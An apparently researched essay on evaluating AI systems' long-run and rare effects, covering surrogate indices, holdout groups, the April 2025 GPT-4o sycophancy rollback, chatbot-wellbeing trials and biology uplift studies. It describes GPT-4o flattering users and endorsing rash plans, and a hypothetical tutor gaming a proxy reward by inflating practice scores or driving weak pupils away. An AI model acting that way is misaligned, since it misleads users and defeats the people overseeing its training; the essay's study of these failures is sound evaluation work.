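If a trial has long-run outcomes for some of its participants, researchers can use them to estimate the long-run effect without assuming surrogacy. Liu, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy*, start from such an estimate and switch to a more precise one only when the estimated gain in precision outweighs the estimated bias. Researchers can't make the first estimate if the trial has no long-run outcomes.

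*Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) proposes testing an index for trial-level surrogacy, because an index that predicts perfectly in one trial may be less accurate in others. Athey and colleagues would like researchers to build a public library of indices that have matched long-run results. This is feasible for job training, because governments have run and followed up such programmes for decades.

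### An AI system without a history

The same calculation could give an AI system a proxy reward for a distant outcome. For example, the developer of an AI tutor might want pupils to do well in a mathematics exam a year later. The developer could use older school records to learn how practice scores, completed lessons and attendance predict exam results, then reward the tutor for raising pupils' predicted results.

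Those records would come from pupils taught by people. Suppose they show that a 10-point rise in practice scores goes with a 4-point rise in exam results. A new version of the tutor raises practice scores by 15 points over the last version, so the index predicts a 6-point gain in the exam. But both versions give generous hints, and a practice score earned with hints reflects less learning. If a 10-point rise in practice scores now goes with only a 1-point rise in exam results, the real gain is 1.5 points. Unlike the gap between Riverside and the other counties, this error doesn't cancel, because it is larger in the arm with the higher practice scores.

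Athey and colleagues describe a similar failure in advertising. If an index is built from data on informative advertisements, it will treat clicks as a sign that people tend to buy. Clickbait would then score well, although it doesn't make people more interested in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error. A trained system is more likely than an advertiser to find this kind of flaw in an index by accident, because it tries so many kinds of behaviour during training.

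The developer should also leave pupils' background out of the reward. Including it does no harm in a randomised comparison, because both arms have similar pupils. But a tutor that was rewarded more for pupils with good past grades could raise its average reward by keeping strong pupils and driving weak ones away. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, note a related objection in medicine, where trial endpoints are generally not allowed to depend on patients' pre-treatment characteristics. They propose learning a score from post-treatment measurements alone and fixing it before the trial starts. They also show that no such score can be fully accurate in some cases, such as when the treatment affects the outcome directly.

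Records from earlier versions of the tutor would be better than school records, but they are always out of date. If the developer releases a version every three months and the outcome takes two years, the newest version with complete results is eight releases old. The link between practice and exam results has to hold across all eight releases. It might hold if the updates are small, but if a new version can suddenly do all of a pupil's homework, the old records describe a different product. There are also no long-run results for an outcome that no system has yet produced.

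### Holdout groups and forecasts

A developer can start building the missing record by keeping a holdout group, a random set of users who stay on the old version after everyone else moves to the new one. This is a randomised trial that continues after the launch decision. If 100,000 pupils stay on the old tutor and about half of pupils pass the exam, comparing them with a much larger group on the new tutor could detect a difference in pass rates of less than half a percentage point.

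The result still arrives too late to affect the release it tests. It is mainly useful for checking whether the index predicted correctly, which can help improve the next index. Several such results would be needed, because a single one of the nine development trials could not have revealed their average bias.

Holdouts are harder to use when a product changes quickly. Everyone outside the group will receive several more updates before the exam, so the comparison measures their combined effect. To isolate one release, the developer would have to freeze a second group on that release. Doing this every three months for a two-year outcome means running about nine versions at once. Pupils may also leave an outdated tutor for a competitor. A company could not justify keeping anyone on a version it had found to be dangerous. If schools rewrite their lessons because of the tutor, the change affects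 pupils in both groups, so the comparison does not capture it.

Human forecasters can use knowledge that isn't in any record. A teacher who watched pupils clicking through hints might predict that practice scores would become a poor measure of learning. But it is hard to know whose forecasts to trust. It takes about 36 independent forecasts with known results to distinguish, with reasonable reliability, someone whose 80 per cent predictions come true 80 per cent of the time from someone whose predictions come true 60 per cent of the time. A developer can collect those within weeks if the questions are about next month, but must wait five years for the first result if they are about five years from now. Until then, accuracy on short-range questions is only a surrogate for accuracy on long-range ones.

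The statistical forecasts give only a rough idea of how far ahead effects can be predicted. GAIN's index predicted well over nine years, but it used records from closely related programmes. Bernard had difficulty predicting effects around ten years ahead in Colombia, and concluded that people should be sceptical of strong claims to predict the effects of actions 50 or 100 years ahead. Both cases involved familiar kinds of treatment, so they are weak evidence about how far ahead anyone can predict the effects of a new kind of AI system.

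Forecasts and holdouts work better together. If everyone moves to the new version, no one can check a forecast of what would have happened under the old one. A holdout keeps some users on the old version, so forecasters can register a prediction for each group before the release, and the developer can later score the predicted difference against the real one.

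## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user tests that favoured a change later withdrawn

A randomised test can reveal a harm only if the developer records an outcome that the harm affects. In April 2025 OpenAI tested a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on a small share of users, who liked it. The company released the update to everyone, but began withdrawing it four days after the release started because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes this fault, sycophancy, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

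### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI combines several reward signals when it trains a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour replies that agree with them. The update also changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

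Changing the weights of the reward signals can change which reply training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings carry a fifth of the weight, the candid reply scores 0.74 overall and the flattering one 0.66. If they carry half, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

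The offline evaluations, which OpenAI treats as a proxy for usefulness, generally looked good, and the A/B test favoured the update. None of the evaluations required for release tracked sycophancy. The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before release. Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results and launched the update.

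OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

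OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block launches over faults such as deception and a bad personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. It was a mistake in this case, but one case isn't enough to determine how much weight testers' impressions should carry. OpenAI would need to compare testers' impressions of many past updates with what happened after release, including updates that made testers uneasy but turned out to be fine.

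### What the randomised comparison measured

OpenAI says its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Nothing in its accounts of the update suggests that the test measured the new model's effect on these incorrectly. But the harm at issue was to users' judgement and wellbeing over time, and a user may approve of a reply that leads them to a worse decision.

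Suppose one conversation in 20 concerns a rash plan. The old model questions the plan, and 50 per cent of those users approve of its reply. The new model endorses the plan, and 90 per cent approve. Overall approval rises by 2 percentage points. A large enough A/B test will detect this gain, but it will not measure what happened to the people who carried out their plans.

The test was also not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings to help judge it. A good result on those ratings confirmed that the training had worked, but added little evidence that the ratings were a good measure.

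In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with flattery that users tire of, but it would help less when someone follows bad advice and still likes the chatbot that gave it.

Neither account reports a measurement of the update's effect on users' judgement or wellbeing. OpenAI withdrew the model because of early feedback and because its published principles discourage sycophancy. The case therefore shows that the A/B test missed a fault serious enough for OpenAI to reverse the release, but not how much harm the fault did.

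### When people prefer the version that serves them worse

Researchers have since run randomised trials that follow chatbot users for several weeks. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran the one closest to the GPT-4o case, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They instructed an earlier version of GPT-4o to be sycophantic, neutral or challenging. Over three weeks, 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations about personal problems with one of these versions or, in a comparison group, had none. Many of the topics involved possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

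People with the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and reported stronger intentions to act on the advice. But they ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 for people with the neutral version. Neither the time they spent with other people nor their emotional wellbeing differed detectably. In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

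A developer who relied on that preference test would have chosen the version that did worse on social satisfaction over three weeks. But the evidence of harm is modest. The difference was small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Three of the four main outcomes, including how well participants felt other people understood them, showed no significant effect. The fourth showed a significant effect, with people who used the sycophantic version becoming nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family.

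*Tailored to you* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Bad advice that users approve of could therefore have consequences outside the chat.

Preferences can also change with exposure. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford varied how strongly a model tried to befriend its users. They used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity that researchers can turn up or down. They recruited 2,028 British adults, each to talk to one of five versions of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

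In the first session, users rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage was 4 points. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers typically use in training, overestimate how much people will like such behaviour later. But users of the friendlier versions showed more lasting attachment. They felt an average of 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

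Yet the friendlier versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. For emotional health, the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which is good evidence against a large average effect over four weeks. Over the trial, 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The friendlier versions caused about one additional case of this pattern for every 23 users. The pattern, which is based on trends in people's ratings, may be an early sign of dependence but is not a diagnosis.

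### Whether chatbot use makes people lonelier

A trial that compares two chatbots can't show whether people would be better off without either. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with this limitation, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

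The March 2025 analysis found slightly less loneliness and dependence with either voice than with text. But it adjusted for the time people spent with the chatbot, which depended on the assigned version, averaging 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for a variable that the treatment affects can undo the balance that randomisation creates. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

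Heavier users did end the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after accounting for how they started. But nobody had assigned them to heavy use, so people whose social lives were getting worse during the month may have turned to the chatbot more.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a three-week trial that included a comparison without a chatbot. The trial assigned 183 people to talk to an AI companion or play word games every day, and found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. With so few people, a simple comparison had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect.

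Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, instead paid people to stop using AI. Their 625 participants had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. Software blocked more than 30 AI assistants for 14 days in one group and for one day in the other. Relative to the one-day group, the 14-day group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely (p = 0.028) and reported meeting more people in person. Emotional state, broader wellbeing and working time did not change detectably.

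Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. This displacement would be hard to detect in a trial where everyone uses a chatbot for a similar time each day. That may explain why changing the chatbot's style had so little effect on loneliness in the other trials.

The result needs replication, because participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. The effect seemed to last another two weeks, but 76 per cent of the 14-day group answered the follow-up survey then, compared with 66 per cent of the one-day group. People in the 14-day group said they were still using AI less, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

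### Effects that these trials can't reach

With 1,000 people in each arm, a simple comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. Adjusting for each person's starting score can make smaller differences detectable. Trials of this size are well suited to common, gradual effects that appear within weeks, such as changes in loneliness, attachment or where people go for advice.

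Randomised trials are poorly suited to detecting rare crises. Suppose a sycophantic model doubles the monthly rate of mental-health crises from one in 10,000 users to two. A one-month trial with 1,000 people per arm would most likely record no crises at all. Detecting the difference would take about 235,000 people per arm, by the formula for comparing rare events. Yet across 500 million users, the model would cause an extra 50,000 crises a month. A large company could enrol enough users, but it would also have to find out about crises that happen outside the chat.

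A developer also cannot ethically assign vulnerable people to a version it suspects of causing crises. Kirk and colleagues warn that their results come from the general population, whereas reports of mental-health crises suggest that some vulnerable users are harmed. They recruited only adults, gave them a button to stop a conversation and report harm, and debriefed them every week. These precautions were necessary, but researchers don't monitor ordinary users, so the trial may understate the risk. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of those who depend on it most.

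Assigning people to less exposure is easier to justify, but it still carries risks. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) found that losing their AI companion would be more painful for users of Replika, a companion app, than losing other favourite products. The study examined mourning and mental health using records from around an app update, rather than by taking companions away at random. When an update reaches everyone at once, however, such a study has no untreated group to show what would have happened without it.

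Other effects, such as lost friendships or the results of a bad career decision, would take years to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues say nobody knows whether the effects they found would grow or level off over months or years. Even a trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve students' wellbeing, lasted only six weeks, according to *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026).

Following people for longer is difficult even without randomisation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, but only 439 responded to a second survey about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. If the people who fared worst were also the least likely to respond, the second survey would make the service look safer than it was. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but any such correction depends on assumptions about the people who did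 not respond. A surrogate index would not avoid the problem, because it also needs long-run records of chatbot users.

### Simulated users

A developer could avoid exposing anyone to a new model by having a language model play the users. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation stops at the new model's reply, but a simulated user would have to respond to that reply. For questions about wellbeing, the simulated user would also have to change over weeks as a person would.

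Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reports a test of a much easier task, predicting clicks on the Upworthy headlines. GPT-4o-mini predicted how often a typical reader would click on each headline, and the researchers compared the predicted effects of changing headlines with the real effects. The raw predictions recovered only 39 per cent of the real effect, so a change that raised clicks by 1 percentage point would appear to raise them by 0.39 points.

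The researchers then used past human results to correct the predictions. A straight-line correction still missed the human result by 3.8 standard errors. Two more flexible methods, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, came close enough that chance could explain the remaining difference. Conditions were unusually good, because the researchers had thousands of past tests of one kind of change and a simple outcome to predict. As with a surrogate index, the correction may not hold for a new kind of change. It may also stop working when a provider updates the model that makes the predictions.

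There is no comparable set of trials for wellbeing. The few trials of chatbot use differ in their participants, treatments and measures, so they provide little data for correcting a simulator's errors. Researchers could start by using simulators to predict the results of new trials before anyone has seen them. The predictions would have to cover loneliness or the quality of people's decisions as well as approval, because even perfect predictions of thumbs-up ratings would have supported releasing the GPT-4o update.

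## Novices in a biology laboratory: a trial of a harmless stand-in task

No ethics committee would approve a trial that gave a random half of would-be attackers access to an AI model and compared how many in each half carried out a successful biological attack. Successful attacks are also so rare that even a very large trial would probably record none. Researchers therefore study volunteers doing harmless laboratory work that requires some of the same skills. They randomly assign access to AI and call any improvement it brings "uplift".

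### The laboratory trial of 2025

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what was then the largest public trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work, and randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

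Participants spent eight weeks working alone on five tasks that together model how someone might build a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group anyone was in.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed it, a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. But these step results are much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear in every comparison and had to complete early steps to reach later ones.

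The clearest difference was on the core task that most participants completed, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a statistically significant gap. However, this second comparison excludes people based on their attendance after random assignment. The groups lost similar numbers, 13 and 12, but the people excluded from each may have differed.

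### Why the result neither shows uplift nor rules it out

The AI group's success rate on the core sequence was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, acknowledges in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two participants could change a result based on so few successes. If two more people in the AI group had completed the sequence, that group would have had the higher success rate.

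The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. By the standard formula, the trial would have needed about 400 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement.

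Because so few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) The interval includes 1, so the estimate doesn't establish that AI helps, although the analysis gave an 85.5 per cent probability that it does. The interval also includes 2, so a doubling is possible.

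The pooled estimate is evidence against very large effects, such as a fivefold increase. But that conclusion depends on an unplanned analysis that treats the five tasks as examples of one kind of work.

### From volunteers' tasks to an attack

Even a precise result would have measured performance only on harmless tasks. The trial gave novices a fully equipped laboratory and did not require them to obtain materials, as an attacker would have to. The tasks were also separate exercises, and some were simplified. The completion rates therefore probably overstate how many novices could do dangerous work on their own. They are weaker evidence of how much AI would help, because AI might be more or less useful for the parts the trial left out.

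Biologists disagree about how much a lack of laboratory experience protects against misuse. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that it offers little protection, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. Their team at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but such experience doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about novices. Before the 2025 results came out, the median virology expert in a forecasting survey expected 30 per cent of the internet group to complete the core sequence, more than four times the actual figure.

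Attackers may also differ from volunteers. Four-fifths of the participants were undergraduates, who worked fixed hours for hourly pay, and 40 per cent of the AI group never gave a model an image of their work. A determined attacker might work longer and use the models better, but would have to avoid attention. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that people with the motive for an attack seldom have the expertise. This is a reason to study novices, since AI could supply the expertise they lack.

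But novices can't represent every kind of attacker. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that organised groups can pool skills and equipment, and that insiders can bypass checks that would stop an outsider. Trials with expert teams would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and original research is harder to score.

A whole plan also has more stages than any one task, and small gains can multiply. Suppose a plan has five independent stages and a novice has a 50 per cent chance of completing each. About 3 per cent of novices would then complete the plan. If AI raises the chance at every stage to 60 per cent, nearly 8 per cent would complete it, about two and a half times as many. But if AI raises the chance to 60 per cent at only four stages and gives bad advice at the fifth, cutting the chance there to 20 per cent, only 2.6 per cent would complete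 the plan.

Bad advice seems to have held back the AI group in 2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers at SecureBio and RAND went through participants' conversations and notebooks for one core task. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 chose both materials and a method that could work, and 12 of those succeeded.

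Choosing the materials required no manual skill, so a lack of manual skill was not the only obstacle. Among people who chose correctly, 41 per cent (12 of 29) succeeded at the bench, compared with the 21 per cent (12 of 56) implied by the original count. Better advice might not have raised everyone else's success rate to 41 per cent, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers.

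Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, which makes a larger effect plausible today. Findings about AI tend to date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 more recent models. By September 2026, 44 per cent had expired (a fifth or less of the original effect remained) and another 34 per cent had weakened. The expired findings were mostly failures that newer models no longer show. However, a better model helps a novice only if the novice asks the right question and can carry out the instructions it gives, so a new laboratory trial is the only direct way to measure how far the 2025 result has dated.

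### Asking forecasters to supply the missing link

SABRE could compare effects on bone density with effects on fractures, but nobody can compare the results of uplift trials with numbers of attacks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues instead asked 77 people to estimate the relationship. They were 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The respondents estimated the chance that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage.

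The median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent among forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results. It rose to 0.7 per cent when forecasters were asked about a hypothetical repeat in which 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. They therefore expected a fivefold effect in the laboratory to go with roughly a doubling of the risk outside it.

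These numbers are weak evidence about the risk. The middle half of the first estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200, and the question covered accidental releases as well as attacks. The median forecaster had also expected AI to raise success on the core tasks from 12 to 27 per cent. Still, anyone who cites the trial as evidence about attacks assumes some relationship between its results and the risk of an attack, and the survey makes that assumption explicit. Researchers could also test one of the survey's forecasts by repeating the trial in 2026. After seeing the results, the median respondent expected 7 per cent of an AI-assisted group to succeed in such a repeat.

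### Newer trials, mostly on paper

Most other uplift trials measure answers or written plans, which are cheaper to collect than laboratory results. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* applied a similar design to hacking, with 157 participants. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology questions as novices without it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on one hard virology test, AI-assisted novices scored 28 per cent, experts 22 per cent, and recent models working alone 55 to 61 per cent. The models working alone may have scored higher than the assisted novices partly because they were newer, but the novices probably also failed to make full use of theirs.

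Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, describe a much larger study of planning, led by Amazon. They asked 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and about 140 of them were assigned biology. Some used web search, some used an unreleased Amazon model, and some used search first and then revised their plan with the model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

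The team found "material uplift" only for radiological plans. A material improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. This rule can miss large relative changes in small probabilities. For biological plans written with the model, the experts' lowest average estimate of the chance of mass casualties was 2.6 per cent. Even a rise from zero to that level would have fallen far short of the required 10 percentage points. Other scores, such as technical accuracy, could have met the requirement but did not.

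Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial with a different baseline. Novices planned a biological task with either Reflection's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3, an existing model from another company. The plans made with Beam scored lower, which suggests that releasing it would add little to the existing risk. The total risk could still grow over a series of such comparisons. If each new model helped novices 10 per cent more than the last, the tenth would help them about 2.6 times as much as the original, though each increase would look small. Reflection has also begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

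### Standards for trials of AI

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out 33 guidelines under five principles. Researchers should check that they measure the ability they care about, that AI access caused any difference they find, that the result applies to the people and settings they discuss, and that the statistics support the claim. They should also share enough for others to verify the work.

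The guidelines recommend fixing the model version, whereas participants in the 2025 trial received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when those models came out in August. Fixing the version would have made it clearer what the trial had tested, but the result would have applied to older models. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers counts four launches of frontier models during the trial. He proposes an in-depth trial about every six months to check the cheaper tests that companies run on each model. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, but he thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

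The guidelines also recommend a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. The stricter threshold reduces false positives but makes real effects harder to detect. The trial of about 400 people per group would need about 680 per group to keep the same chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the effect is a danger, missing it can be worse than a false alarm. Kelly and colleagues also ask for effect sizes with intervals, which are more useful here than knowing only whether a result is significant.

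Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run such trials. The interviewees said that models change quickly, that participants' familiarity with AI varies and keeps shifting, and that real settings are hard to seal off. In the 2025 trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions, but keeping a control group away from AI may become harder as more people rely on it. A group without AI will also become a less realistic measure of what an attacker could otherwise do.

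### Acting on an uncertain result

Developers have to choose safeguards before anyone can know whether those safeguards will prevent an attack. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added protections in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all did so. Amazon's rule was instead to look for positive evidence of material uplift. The 2025 laboratory trial found no significant uplift but could not rule out a doubling, so its result would favour safeguards under the first approach but not under Amazon's.

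The forecasts roughly show why a developer might act without proof. If the yearly risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, and an outbreak did $1 trillion of damage, the expected cost would be $4 billion a year. Even a tenth of that could justify expensive precautions. But a developer who adds safeguards whenever a trial fails to rule out harm will always add them, because no feasible trial can exclude a very small increase. The developer therefore needs to state beforehand how large an effect the trial must exclude. The pooled estimate from 2025, taken at face value, would make a tripling of success on a typical task unlikely, but not a doubling.

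Good safeguards also take months to build, so METR advises companies to have them ready before a trial shows they are needed. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Rewarding a model for refusing

One common safeguard is training a model to refuse dangerous requests. In a simple version, a human or automated judge rates how harmful each request is, based only on the conversation, and the model earns a reward for refusing the harmful ones and answering the rest. The true outcome is the number of attacks prevented, but no developer can observe whether a given refusal prevented one. A refusal prevents an attack only if the person would have attempted one, the answer would have made the difference, and no other source would have provided it.

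Uplift trials help show whether an answer would have made a difference. If an unguarded model doesn't help novices, refusing them prevents nothing, however accurately the model picks out dangerous requests. The 2025 laboratory trial ran without filters, so it tested how much help the models could give, not how well refusals withhold it. In the study of biology questions, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. A model's capability can therefore be a poor guide to how well its safeguards work. So can its score on a benchmark such as *ABC-Bench* (2026), on which leading models match or exceed experts, because the scores leave out the tasks that models refused.

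After the radiological result, Amazon trained the model on examples aimed at the weaknesses it had found and updated its content filters. In a follow-up test with the same framework, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is a stronger check on the safeguards than counting refusals because it measures what people can produce with the model's help. But experts were still judging plans that nobody had carried out, which Gupta and colleagues regard as unavoidable.

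Researchers could run a closer test by randomly assigning novices to a guarded or an unguarded version of the same model, after adding the harmless laboratory tasks to the list of things the guarded version must refuse. Comparing how many people in each group finished the tasks would show whether refusals prevent completed work or only send people to another source. A developer could repeat this for several refusal policies and see whether the policies the judge scores higher also stop more people. Extending the result to real attacks would still require judgement, because there have been no AI-assisted biological attacks to learn from, whereas doctors investigating a suspected poison can often study people already exposed to it.

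## Smoking and anthrax: causal conclusions where nobody may be assigned to harm

Researchers running a randomised trial of smoking would have had to assign young people to smoke or abstain for decades and then count the lung cancers in each group. No one could have justified that once doctors suspected that smoking caused lung cancer. But millions had already chosen to smoke, so researchers could compare them with people who had not. Inhaled anthrax is so rare that researchers testing treatments had almost no patients to compare, so the US regulator accepted evidence from infected animals instead.

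### The early evidence on smoking

When Doll and Hill (1950) investigated the rise in lung cancer, the two main possible causes were air pollution and tobacco. Cigarette smoking and some kinds of pollution had both increased over the previous half-century, so the trends alone could not show which was responsible. In Germany in 1939, Müller had found only 3 non-smokers among 86 men with lung cancer, but most men smoked anyway. Doll and Hill therefore compared 649 men with lung cancer with 649 male hospital patients of similar age who had other diseases. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the other patients.

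This design, a case-control study, compares the past exposures of people who already have the disease with those of people who don't. Researchers can therefore study a rare disease with few participants. However, the design relies on people's memories, and hospital patients may smoke more or less than the general population.

Follow-up studies avoid both problems by recording people's smoking habits first and then recording who dies. Burney (1959), then the US Surgeon General, cited yearly lung cancer death rates of 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. The heavy smokers' rate was about 24 times the non-smokers' rate. People who had quit had a lower risk than those who still smoked, especially if they had quit at least ten years earlier.

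Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, accepted that nobody would ever prove mathematically that smoking causes lung cancer. He argued that action required strong signs that smoking was an important cause and a very low probability that some other factor was the main one. By then few people disputed that smokers got more lung cancer, and the remaining dispute was about whether some other factor was the main cause.

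### Fisher's hidden cause and Cornfield's reply

Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had done most to establish randomisation in experiments, suggested that some people's genes might both incline them to smoke and make them prone to lung cancer. The genes would then be a confounder, and smoking could be harmless. In support, he pointed out that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than non-identical twins did. This was evidence that genes influence smoking, but not that the same genes cause lung cancer.

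Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), replied that smokers' excess risk was too large for such an explanation. To see why, suppose that smoking is harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *r*. A share *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers carry the gene, and people without it have a risk of *k*.

- The average risk among smokers is *k*[1 + (*r* − 1)*p*₁].
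- The average risk among non-smokers is *k*[1 + (*r* − 1)*p*₀].
- The risk ratio is therefore RR = [1 + (*r* − 1)*p*₁] / [1 + (*r* − 1)*p*₀].

This ratio can't exceed *r*, because the top is at most *r* and the bottom is at least 1. It can't exceed *p*₁/*p*₀ either, because the top times *p*₀ is *p*₀ + (*r* − 1)*p*₀*p*₁, while the bottom times *p*₁ is *p*₁ + (*r* − 1)*p*₀*p*₁, which is larger.

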